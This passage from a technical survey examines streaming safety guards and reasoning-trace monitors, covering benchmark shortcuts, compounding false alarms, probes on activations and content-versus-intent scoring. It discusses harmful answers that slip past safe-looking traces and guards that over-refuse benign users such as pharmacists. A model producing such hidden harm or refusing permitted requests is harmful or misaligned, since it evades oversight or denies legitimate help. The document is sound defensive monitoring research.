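Saffron-1 is a reward model for search that scores every possible next token in a single pass, whereas an ordinary PRM has to run once for each candidate token. To train it, Qiu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 1B, a classifier designed for responses, score about 4 million prefixes, and Saffron-1 learned to predict those scores. The scores range from −10 to +10, and most of Saffron-1's predictions were within 1 of Llama Guard's. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 90% of the time with no defence. With the same amount of computation, best-of-N reduced this to 58% and Saffron-1 to 41%. The responses were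 at most 32 tokens long.

The comparison with Llama Guard shows that Saffron-1 imitates it well, but not that Llama Guard judged the prefixes correctly. When Yu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B after every sentence of safe responses that included reasoning, it flagged 59% of the responses at least once. This figure doesn't carry over directly to Saffron-1's labels, because the study used different texts and a larger model. But it gives reason to doubt those labels, since a classifier can be quite good on complete responses and still label unfinished ones poorly.

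### What the timing benchmark rewards

The 813 responses used to test both Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard are all unsafe, and in 91% of them the marked sentence is the first one. An alarm at the first token counts as on time, so a rule that flagged every response immediately would be on time in 100% of cases. The same rule would score 91% on the Qwen team's stricter measure, which requires the first alarm to fall within the marked sentence. Qwen3Guard scores 86%.

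Only the false positive rate on a separate set of responses shows what is wrong with such a rule:

| Guard | On time | Missed | False positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, 0.3 billion parameters | 91.3% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion parameters | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Flag everything at once | 100% | 0% | 100% |

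The smallest StreamGuard is much worse than the largest at judging responses on the standard benchmarks, with an average F1 of 75.3 against 81.9, but the two score almost the same on the timing benchmark. The timing benchmark therefore measures little of what makes the largest model better.

A different timing test suggests that some of these guards flag harm too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to flag responses before that token, often near the beginning. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on individual keywords. Their own guard follows the human-marked positions more closely. It monitors features inside an existing full-response guard that are more active on unsafe text than on safe text, so it needs no token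 labels.

This evidence is limited because Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and chose responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate. They also show the timing only as a distribution of positions and don't report how many alarms were early or by how much. But the finding is compatible with Qwen3Guard's 86%. If the first sentence is the harmful one, a guard can raise an alarm several words before the harmful part and still identify the right sentence.

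A guard that forecasts harm, such as StreamGuard, is not necessarily wrong to raise an alarm before harmful text appears. But Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor were trained on labels that mark the text before the harm as safe, so an early alarm from either is an error by that standard.

### Judging the request instead of the response

A guard may judge only the request if harm in its training data nearly always starts at the response's first token. Lenin and colleagues found this with an early version of HaloGuard 2.0. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its first training set had any safe text before the harm.

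A test for the shortcut used 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The early guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. If its verdicts on the two responses had been unrelated, it would have flagged only the safe one in about 18% of pairs, so something the responses share must have driven most of its decisions.

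Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard was judging the request. The pairs alone don't prove this, because the paired responses can also share a topic and vocabulary, but other evidence supports it. On the harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later, intermediate version, 37% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response, too early for the response to contain anything of substance.

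The company then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new responses, many of them in matched pairs, and averaged the copy's weights with those of the early guard. The average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. The true improvement may be smaller, because Lenin and colleagues generated the new data to correct errors the guard made on those same benchmarks, although they excluded the benchmark items themselves.

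Averaging the weights also restored part of the shortcut. In an earlier round of this work, the retrained guard had a recall of 72.6% for harm that began partway through a response and a benchmark F1 of 76.3. The averaged guard had a recall of 47.6% and an F1 of 81.0. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would choose the averaged guard, which misses more of the harm that begins partway through.

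The 13.9% applies to one company's early guard, and other guards may not do as badly. Yu and colleagues' tests suggest that Qwen3Guard's streaming version does use the response in its judgments. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 34% of the harmful responses after one sentence, 53% after two and 67% after six. A guard that judged only the request would have made nearly all its decisions at the beginning. Judging only the request also works less well on WildGuardTest, which contains many safe responses to harmful-sounding requests. Qwen3Guard's F1 there was 77.0, compared with 58.9 for the early HaloGuard.

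StreamGuard's headline results don't show whether it uses the response or only the request. In its training data, unsafe responses occur only after unsafe requests, so Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for those requests. A guard trained this way can learn never to flag a response to a safe request. It could then, just by classifying requests well, flag most of the 813 unsafe responses on time and pass most of the harmless XSTest responses, whose requests sound risky but are benign. Its F1 of 77.8 on WildGuardTest is better evidence that it also uses the response.

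A guard can reasonably use the request to predict whether a response will be harmful. If a model answers a certain kind of request harmfully nine times out of ten, an accurate forecast score starts at 0.9 before the first word. But a filter on requests could give an application the same information without running a guard at every token. A streaming guard is worth running only if its score changes when the response develops unexpectedly.

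### Controls for the shortcut

A prompt-only baseline shows how much of a result the request can explain. The tester hides the response, predicts the label from the request alone, and compares the result with the guard's score. The dataset behind the Streaming Content Monitor makes a rough version easy to calculate, because Li and colleagues report whether each response answers a harmful request:

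| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 12,677 | 160 |
| Safe response | 6,091 | 10,154 |

A rule that flags every response to a harmful request, whatever the response contains, catches 98.8% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 37.5% of the safe ones, for a macro F1 of 0.78. The monitor's macro F1 is much higher, at 0.95, so it must be using the content of the response.

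The monitor may still not be recognising harm. Safe responses to harmful requests average 163 words in this dataset, while harmful ones average 416. Many of the short ones are probably refusals, which are easy to recognise from their first few words. Writing style may be a second clue. Li and colleagues added harmful responses from a model without safety training. Judging from the counts, this model wrote about 40% of the harmful responses they first collected and none of the safe ones, so a monitor could gain accuracy by recognising its style. The monitor scored lower on other data. Fang and colleagues measured an average F1 of 74.5 across three public benchmarks, although differences in what each benchmark counts as harmful probably explain part of the drop.

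Responses that become harmful after the first sentence test whether a guard can detect the change. The timing benchmark has only about 73 of these among its 813 responses, so its overall result is weak evidence of how well guards handle them. A better report would give the results for these cases separately and distinguish alarms raised before the harmful sentence from alarms raised within it, since the current definition of "on time" includes both.

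Matched harmless responses are the most direct control, but they have to match the harmful ones in more than the request. In an early attempt by Lenin and colleagues, different models wrote the safe and the harmful responses. Training on those pairs raised the share of test pairs that the guard judged correctly from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned in part to recognize which model wrote each response. Having the same model write both removes that clue. The harmless response should also answer the question at similar length, because a refusal is recognizable from its opening words.

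The safety leaflet and the guide to poisoning in the medicines example would make a good test pair. They share their first three steps, so a high forecast of harm at step 3 would be reasonable for both. The test would measure whether their scores then separate, and how quickly. A guard that can't withdraw an alarm fails on the leaflet if it raises one at step 3, even if the forecast behind the alarm was accurate.

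### The cost of checking repeatedly

A guard that checks a response fifty times has fifty chances to stop it by mistake. If each check has a false alarm rate a, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a = 2% and n = 50, this comes to 64%. A guard that correctly passes 98% of harmless steps would therefore interrupt nearly two thirds of harmless responses. Keeping the total at 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per check.

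In practice, the checks aren't independent, because consecutive prefixes share almost all of their text. A guard that wrongly flags one prefix is likely to flag the next as well. The false alarms therefore fall on fewer responses, which lowers the total. Waiting for two alarms in a row, as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard does, also becomes less useful. The table assumes a 2% false alarm rate at every check and fifty checks per response.

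| How false alarms are related | Stopped after one alarm | Stopped after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 2% |
| An alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another | 41% | 22% |
| A response triggers every check or none | 2% | 2% |

Waiting for a second alarm almost eliminates false stops if the first was a random spike. It helps much less if the guard misclassified the text because of its content, since it will probably make the same error on the next prefix. For guards that check every token, the lower rows are probably more realistic, because one extra token seldom changes the meaning.

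Correlation also affects which users get interrupted. Suppose that 90% of harmless responses never trigger a false alarm, while the other 10% concern sensitive subjects and trigger one at 20% of checks. The average is still 2% per check, and only about 10% of all harmless responses are stopped, but these include nearly every harmless response on a sensitive subject. Pharmacists who asked about dangerous drug combinations would find the application almost unusable, even though the overall rate looks acceptable.

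Requiring two alarms also causes misses. If harm lasts for two steps and the guard has an independent 80% chance of detecting it at each step, a single-alarm rule catches it 96% of the time and a two-alarm rule 64%. Harm confined to a single step cannot trigger the two-alarm rule. HaloGuard 2.0 reduces this problem by stopping the response after a single token if that token's score is very high. The Streaming Content Monitor instead stops after a chosen number of harmful tokens, which needn't be consecutive. If each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, at least two false alarms occur somewhere in fifty checks 26% of the time, and the risk grows with the length of the response.

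A guard designed to judge finished text can wrongly flag many safe responses when it checks them before they are complete. Yu and colleagues ran several guards after every sentence of safe responses, including reasoning, from their StreamSafe dataset. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of these responses at some point, although its F1 on complete responses from the same dataset was 95.3. The streaming version flagged 13%. Repeated checking explains some of the 45%, and the model's lack of training on partial text probably explains some too, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

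StreamGuard's 4.5% and SentGuard's 7.41% are already rates per response, so the formula doesn't apply to them, but they still depend on response length. The responses in SentGuard's tests averaged 16 checks, so 7.41% corresponds to about 0.5% per check if the checks are independent. Reasoning traces in the *HarmThoughts* dataset average 56 sentences. At the same rate per check, SentGuard would stop about 24% of harmless traces of that length. Correlated alarms would make the increase smaller, while the informal style of reasoning could make it larger. A developer monitoring long traces therefore has to measure the false positive rate on harmless traces of similar length.

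## Predicting a harmful answer from an unfinished reasoning trace

A guard that checks the reasoning trace could stop a harmful answer before the model starts writing it. This only works if an unfinished trace predicts whether the answer will be harmful. In recent tests it often did, but largely because the request had already determined the outcome, and in those cases scoring the individual steps adds little.

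### Why a trace is harder to judge than an answer

An answer usually keeps to one position, but a trace is working text that changes direction and mixes safe sentences with unsafe ones. A model has to consider dangerous possibilities in order to reject them or warn about them. For example, step 3 of the medicines trace, about cases in which nobody notices the early signs, belongs in the reasoning behind a good leaflet. Xiang and colleagues prompt their judge model to check for harmful material buried in long harmless passages, and for traces that refuse only after setting out the harmful material.

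Guards trained on answers are poor at judging reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 800 answers and 800 traces from commercial reasoning models, about half of them unsafe, and tested six existing guards. In every reported comparison, F1 was lower on traces than on answers, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. The guards were also poor at judging answers. Their best F1 on answers was 67%, which is what flagging everything would score on a set that is half unsafe.

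The same team trained a guard, ReasoningShield, on 7,000 traces. On complete traces with human labels, the 3-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 91.8% on traces from open models and 81.4% on traces from commercial models, which were not in its training data. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general model, scored 89.0% and 82.5% when prompted with ReasoningShield's instructions, but 80.8% and 74.0% with an older guard's instructions. Much of the improvement over older guards may therefore come from the instructions on how to read a trace.

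These figures are for whole traces, and the labels describe what a trace contains, not what the answer will say. ReasoningShield scores a trace's content, so its accuracy is not evidence that anyone can predict the answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) instead has a text monitor predict from the trace whether the answer will give a malicious user anything useful. A trace that covers dangerous options but ends in a refusal should score high on harmful content and low on predicted harm in the answer.

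Older guards did better when Li and colleagues ran them on one window of a trace at a time. The best reached an F1 of 85.3%, compared with 92.5% for ReasoningShield. Short windows presumably make a harmful passage easier to detect, which supports using step scores to find harmful content. *TRACE* (2026), a newer benchmark, requires separate labels for the trace and the answer, with exact quotations as evidence. The quotations would let researchers check which step a label is based on.

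### How often the trace and the answer differ

*Chain of Risk* calls an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer a leak, and a safe-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer an escape. Two language models scored each trace and answer, and either counted as unsafe if its average score on any safety principle was at least 4 out of 5. Across 15 models with 41,000 prompts each, leaks made up 0.02% to 3.05% of responses and escapes 0.03% to 1.69%. Leaks were more common in nine models and escapes in six.

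The rates are low partly because most responses were safe at both stages. For a guard that reads traces, the important figure is the share of harmful answers that follow a safe-looking trace. Counts from a separate set of about 2,000 prompts give a minimum for that share. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, produced 425 unsafe answers but 336 unsafe traces, so at least 89 of those answers (21%) must have followed a trace below the threshold. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the minimum was 34 of 632 (5%). Some of these traces may have fallen just short of the threshold, but a guard that applied the same standard perfectly would still have let the answers through.

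*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports more frequent mismatches. A guard model called WildGuard labeled each trace and answer, and the two labels disagreed in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, a model planned to suggest only harmless prank calls but then proposed faking an emergency. Some of the other disagreements are probably WildGuard's mistakes, since mislabeling either the trace or the answer can create a mismatch.

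In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models and used GPT-4o to divide each trace into segments and label each segment's purpose. Models with a larger share of directly harmful text in their traces also gave riskier answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. The correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that a harmful passage in one trace predicts a harmful answer to the same request.

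Even the average share of harmful text in a model's traces can be a poor guide to how harmful its answers are. Directly harmful text made up about 23% of the traces from both the largest DeepSeek-R1 and the smallest Qwen3 model, but the average risk of their answers on a 100-point scale was 23 for DeepSeek-R1 and 65 for the Qwen3 model. A developer therefore can't predict much about the answer from a step's high content score without also knowing how that model usually finishes.

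### Outcomes that the request settles

Researchers often report how well a method predicts harmful answers as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. A method can reach a high AUROC using the request alone, much as a guard on responses can do well by judging only what the user asked.

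Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests, half of them harmfully. It would always answer 400 of the requests harmfully and another 400 safely, however many times it reasoned about them. For the other 200, the outcome depends on what the model writes in its trace. A predictor that knows which of these three groups each request belongs to, but never reads a trace, would be right about 90% of the answers and have an AUROC of 98%, yet it would do no better than chance on the 200 requests where the trace determines the outcome.

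An early score can be accurate on the 800 settled requests, but it adds nothing to a filter on requests. On the 200 open requests, an accurate score starts close to 0.5 and has to change once the trace starts heading toward a harmful or harmless answer.

The forecast also limits how much later steps can matter. Let V be the true forecast after some step, with a judge that returns only 0 or 1. If we square the contribution of each later step and add up the squares, the expected total is at most

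V(1 − V).

V(1 − V) is 0.25 when V is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when V is 0.95. When a trace is almost certain to end harmfully, later steps usually have little effect on the outcome, so any large positive or negative contributions a PRM assigns to them are mostly noise.

### Cutting traces short

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested how early in a reasoning trace the outcome is settled in four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight traces per prompt. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight answers from each cut. Four guard models then labelled the answers as refusals or compliance.

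If q is the share of refusals among the eight answers from one prefix, 4q(1 − q) is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Tossing a fair coin for each answer would give an average of 0.875. The actual average was below 0.2 for every model after 20% of the trace, and it fell further as the prefixes grew longer. An average of 0.2 could mean that each prefix leads to its more common outcome about 94% of the time, or that 23% of prefixes are equally likely to lead to either outcome and each of the rest always leads to the same one.

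Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. That would follow if the models kept reasoning after the cut, but they seem to have answered directly from the shortened trace. If so, the low figure shows that a model answers consistently when stopped at 20%, not that it would give the same answer after a full trace. A model that always refused when stopped at 20% and always complied after a full trace would score 0 at both points.

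The second experiment makes a more direct comparison by having the models answer each prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without it. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. So for most prompts, the trace adds little to what the request already determines. The answers were somewhat less stable than these percentages suggest, because a prompt whose refusal rate fell from 90% to 55% would keep its label. The remaining 3% to 30% are the prompts where a score based on the reasoning has the most to offer over one based only on the request.

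A probe supports this conclusion. It predicted refusal or compliance from the models' internal activations at the first token of the trace, with an AUROC of 84% to 95%. The token's text predicted almost nothing, so the information must come from how the model had processed the request. A PRM that reads only text has the request but not these activations, so it would have to learn from experience what that model usually refuses.

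The most useful experiment for step scores measured the effect of single changes of direction in a trace. Three frontier models labelled each sentence in traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever a trace switched sides, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from the trace cut off just before the switch and 100 from the trace cut off just after it. The difference in refusal rates measures how much the step contributed to refusal rather than to harm.

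Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Some of the others may have had small effects, because near an even split the test can only detect shifts of roughly 14 percentage points or more. A PRM that raised its harm score whenever a sentence leaned towards complying would usually do so for sentences with no detectable effect on the answer. The significant switches moved the outcome in the direction their wording suggested in 87% to 98% of cases, but there were only about 9 to 19 of them per 100 traces.

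### Following a prediction through the trace

Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted harm rather than refusal, and their results allow for the trace to contribute more to the prediction. They trained probes on the activations of seven reasoning models to predict whether WildGuard would label the final answer harmful. Running a probe at every token produces a trajectory of predictions as the model reasons.

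A probe that read only the latest token was unstable. Its prediction moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, and its AUROC averaged 72.0%. Keeping the highest value so far of each feature that the probe extracts from the activations raised the average AUROC to 92.5% and made the predictions much smoother. The activations at a single point are therefore a poor basis for a step score, even one meant to describe that step. A better step score would be the change in the prediction over the step, with each prediction calculated from everything up to that point.

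In the same paper, three language models also read the complete trace and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. The best had an average AUROC of about 82%. The comparison favoured the probes, which were trained for the task and could use the request, whereas the language models received only the trace. It therefore doesn't show that activations contain information that the text lacks. A text classifier with the same training and input as the probes would be a fairer baseline.

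AUROC also makes the text-based predictions look more useful than they were. One of the language models, Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of around 80% on four of the reasoning models, but its F1 on them was only 36% to 57%. Harmful answers were uncommon, so many of the answers it predicted would be harmful were not.

Predictions of harm improved gradually as the probe read more of the trace, while predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5% of the trace as they ever became. When the amount read was measured in tokens rather than percentages, predictions of harm stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens. A guard could therefore get most of the available information fairly early in a very long trace, but not from the request alone.

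This seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' finding that little changes after the first fifth. One possible explanation is that early reasoning determines whether a model will help, while later reasoning determines how dangerous that help will be. In the medicines trace, it is almost certain after step 1 that the model will answer, but after step 3 the answer could still be a leaflet or a guide to poisoning. A test that labels answers only as refusal or compliance would label both as compliance. Repeating the truncation experiment with harm labels, and letting the models finish their reasoning after each cut, would test this explanation.

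The trajectory's shape helped most when the ordinary probe did badly. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features such as the trajectory's trend, volatility and final value. It added an average of 21.7 points in the 34 combinations of model, training data and test data where the probe's AUROC was below 70%. The most informative features for harm described where the prediction settled, while those for mathematics described how much it fluctuated. A high score at one step is therefore weaker evidence of a harmful answer than a score that stays high until the end of the trace.

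The probe and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40% of escapes (harmful answers that follow safe-looking traces) at a false positive rate of 5%. That is well above chance, and a guard that relied on the text would presumably catch very few of them. But each method still missed more than half of these answers, which are the cases where a monitor of internal activations would be most valuable.

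### Steps that change the outcome

The request doesn't strictly determine whether the answer is harmful, because adding a sentence to the trace can change the outcome. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided traces into segments and labelled each as a question, harmful, a move towards safety or none of these. Questions such as whether the request violates a policy were common before safe answers and nearly absent before unsafe ones. They were also the segments most likely to lead directly to a move towards safety.

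That pattern alone doesn't show that the questions cause safe answers, since a model may ask them more often about requests it was going to refuse anyway. But Kim and colleagues also inserted such questions into traces while the model was writing. On one benchmark of harmful requests, this raised the share of DeepSeek-R1 7B's answers that a guard model rated safe from 53% to 90%. When Ri and colleagues tested a version of the method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 33%, but refusals of benign requests rose from 21% to 45%.

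A single step can therefore contribute a lot even if the model seldom writes such a step unprompted. Ordinary traces contain few steps that matter, so step contributions are hard to learn from them. Researchers could create more examples by inserting sentences into traces, because they would know exactly what they changed and could sample answers with and without it. The training data would also need benign requests, because an inserted question that makes the model refuse a pharmacist would lower the forecast of harm as much as one that makes it refuse a poisoner.

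Some models may also shift towards a harmful answer very late in their reasoning. Yin and colleagues (2025), as discussed by Ri and colleagues, found that many poorly aligned reasoning models detect a harmful request and maintain a strong internal refusal signal through most of the trace, but the signal drops sharply just before the answer. In such a model, a low harm score halfway through could fit all the evidence in the trace and activations up to that point, and the answer could still be harmful.

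Gao and colleagues also argue that risk is concentrated near the end of unsafe traces, but they infer this indirectly, from how well a trace's overall risk matches the risk of its answer. A poor match doesn't show where the harmful segments are. Plotting the labelled segments by position would settle the point. Until someone has done this for the model in question, a guard that has flagged nothing by the middle of a trace should keep checking to the end, and then check the answer as well.

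## Unclear intent and steps that look harmless

A guard that reads the whole trace and the answer can still lack the information needed to judge whether anyone will get hurt. The text rarely shows what the user wants the answer for, and the conversation may be only one part of a larger task.

### What the text reveals about the user

Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask which medicines are dangerous together wants to hurt someone. Suppose also that the text so far, including the request, is ten times as likely to come from a malicious asker as from any other. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio:

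odds of malice = (1/999) × 10 ≈ 0.01.

The probability of malice is therefore about 1%. A guard that stopped every such conversation would stop about 100 innocent users for each malicious one. For the odds to be even, a malicious user would have to be 999 times as likely as an innocent one to write the same text, and few requests are that revealing unless the user states a harmful purpose.

The tenfold ratio has to come from the user's messages, because the model's own steps add no evidence about motive. The model writes its trace from the request and whatever else it has been given, so it would be just as likely to write the same steps for a pharmacist who had sent the same words. Step 3 of the medicines trace, about cases in which nobody notices the early signs, may sound like a poisoner's thought, but it was the model's. In symbols,

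P(malice | x, y≤t) = P(malice | x).

A PRM can get better at predicting the answer as the trace grows, but the trace should not change the estimate of the user's motive that the PRM formed from the request. The one exception is a PRM that reads requests poorly, since the trace may mention a detail of the request that the PRM missed.

Further messages from the user add evidence. If a malicious user is twice as likely as a benign one to send each of eight messages, and the messages are independent given the user's motive, the combined likelihood ratio is 2⁸ = 256. This raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 20%. If the eight messages nearly repeat one question, the ratio stays close to 2 and the probability close to 0.2%.

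Users can also explain why they are asking, for example by saying they are doctors who need to know a maximum dose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts that such claims can make a harmless interpretation more likely even though Claude usually can't verify them. How much a claim should count depends on how often impostors also make it, and it carries no information if they make it as often as real doctors do.

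### Deciding with a low probability of malice

Whether a 1% chance of malice justifies a refusal depends on what is at stake. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, then choose the response that is best for them as a group. Its example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most senders are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can say what not to combine and why. Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making such a gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million would misuse the help. Other tasks are acceptable even if most users have bad motives, because they can do little harm or because they greatly benefit the remaining users.

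A simple formula captures most of this. Let p be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, H the extra harm that each of them could do with it, and B the benefit to each of the others. Answering is better on balance if

(1 − p) × B > p × H.

With p = 1%, refusing is better only if the harm is more than 99 times the benefit. With p at one in a million, the harm has to be about a million times the benefit, which is conceivable for a weapon that could kill thousands but not for a list of drug interactions. Because H counts only extra harm, it is small for anything printed on a package insert. The formula leaves out some of Anthropic's other considerations, such as consent and the vulnerability of the people involved, and nobody can measure H or B precisely. But it shows why the probability of malice is a poor harm score. A guard that stopped responses only when malice was more likely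 than not would let through the most dangerous answers whenever the user revealed little about their intent.

### Disagreement about policy

If the context showed that the user was a nurse, there would be little doubt about motive, but a hospital website and a children's app could still have different rules about showing the answer. A guard's single probability of "unsafe" doesn't separate uncertainty about intent from differences in policy. A score of 0.5 might mean that the user's intent is unclear, or that half the guard's training labels came from a policy that forbids such text.

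Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently across applications. To create the label, the Qwen team split the training data in half and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, which made one guard in each pair stricter. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items that the two guards classified differently were labelled "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself about which mixture produced the stricter guard, but the procedure works either way. A larger model later helped to correct the labels.

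"Controversial" therefore means that an item is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe in this training set. This is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for disagreement. If two companies had opposite rules on a subject and the training data consistently followed one of them, both guards would learn that rule, and items on that subject would not be labeled controversial.

An application treats controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The guard assigns the same labels in both modes, so any change in F1 comes from how the benchmark labels borderline cases. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version that judges complete texts.

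| Benchmark | Text judged | F1, strict | F1, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Requests | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Requests | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | Requests | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| XSTest | Responses | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Think | Output of reasoning models | 84.0 | 83.3 |

Switching from strict to loose mode raises the score on OpenAI Moderation by 12.5 points and lowers it on Aegis by 15.4, so no fixed treatment of borderline requests suits both. A 4-billion-parameter guard trained without the third label had only one boundary. It scored 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation and 86.1 on Aegis, while a guard trained with the label scored 80.2 and 90.9 in its better mode for each benchmark. Much of the apparent error in a guard's benchmark results can therefore be a difference of policy.

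The choice of mode matters much less for responses, where the largest difference between modes is on SafeRLHF. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmarks allow borderline requests because the model may still answer them safely, while others block them before they reach the model. Another likely reason is that a response shows what help the user would get, whereas a request leaves both the help and the user's purpose unclear. An unfinished reasoning trace probably falls between the two, since early on it contains little more than the request.

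*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of policy more directly by applying different rules to the same texts. Annotators placed 4,000 requests and responses in five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict rule counts only the benign tier as safe, the moderate rule also accepts the second tier, and the loose rule accepts the third as well. Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests was 19.2% lower under the loose rule than under the strict one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each rule.

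Part of that drop occurs because F1 falls when the harmful class shrinks, and half the items are unsafe under the strict rule but only a quarter under the loose one. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate under both rules would have an F1 of 90% under the strict rule and 82% under the loose one. The rest of the drop suggests that a guard trained to separate safe from unsafe doesn't rank degrees of harm very well.

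*FlexGuard* instead proposes a guard that outputs a severity score from 0 to 100, with each application setting its own threshold, such as 20 for strict and 60 for loose. This sensibly separates measuring harm from deciding how much to allow, and it would suit step scores too. But a single threshold per application only sets how much harm is allowed, not which kinds. It can't accommodate both a site that allows violent fiction but bans sexual content and a site that does the reverse, although a separate threshold for each category could.

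The severity scores also depend partly on policy. Ding and colleagues took their training texts from two existing datasets and rescaled the scores into one range for texts labeled safe and another for texts labeled unsafe, so the datasets' policies still influence the new scale. One of the criteria for severity is how clear the intent is, so judgments about motive still affect the score.

### Scoring the content instead of the motive

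A harm score arguably doesn't need to guess at motives, because a judge can assess what a text would help a reader do without knowing who the reader is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to comply or refuse according to how malicious a request seemed. One of them, o3, fully answered a technical question but refused a request for the same information in more suspicious words. The newer policy is based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. In training, the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a dangerous response gets a low reward however useful it is.

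On dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe responses 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so a controlled comparison of two smaller models is better evidence for training on output safety. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of responses as safe for the model trained this way and 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. Scoring the output rather than the user's motive therefore made the model more helpful without reducing safety.

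The policy still gives some weight to motive. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model is supposed to refuse even general information it would otherwise give. The results also don't establish how accurately the reward model would score an unfinished response, because it judged only final answers.

For the medicines question, a list of interactions and warning signs should get the same content score whether a pharmacist or a poisoner reads it. The developer then has to choose a threshold based on how many readers would misuse the list. Content scoring therefore leaves the question of intent to the application's policy, where the developer can at least state the assumption openly.

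This only works if judges can assess the danger of dual-use content, which is the task they find hardest. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of requests. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Four students rated the harm in responses to 120 of the requests on a scale from 0 to 3 to check the paper's automatic grader.

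| Request | Grader's average distance from the human mean | One person's average distance from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Dual-use | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Malicious | 0.21 | 0.26 |

On benign and malicious requests, the grader was closer to the human average than a typical rater was. On dual-use requests, its error was about four times as large and nearly all in one direction, and the raters differed from each other about twice as much. All the responses came from one model and the raters were computer science students, so the exact figures may not carry over to experts. But the raters saw complete responses, and the task is unlikely to have been easier with only a prefix.

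The grader's verdicts also cast doubt on the common practice of answering dual-use requests in general terms. Across 20 models, it judged 58% of these high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The figure was 19% when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The grader made large errors on this type of request, so the 58% could be far from the true rate. Still, Uppaal and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that an answer without any procedure can tell the reader how something works and where its weak points are. If so, a PRM that checks only for quantities and instructions will give some harmful steps a low content score.

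In 25% of the sets of dual-use paraphrases, a model also responded safely to some wordings and unsafely to others. Some of these differences could be chance, because most models ran with their default sampling settings and might have given both safe and unsafe responses to a single wording. If the rest were caused by the wording, two requests with the same meaning can differ considerably in how likely they are to lead to an unsafe response, and a guard that gave them equal scores would misjudge that likelihood for at least one.

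### Harm that no single step contains

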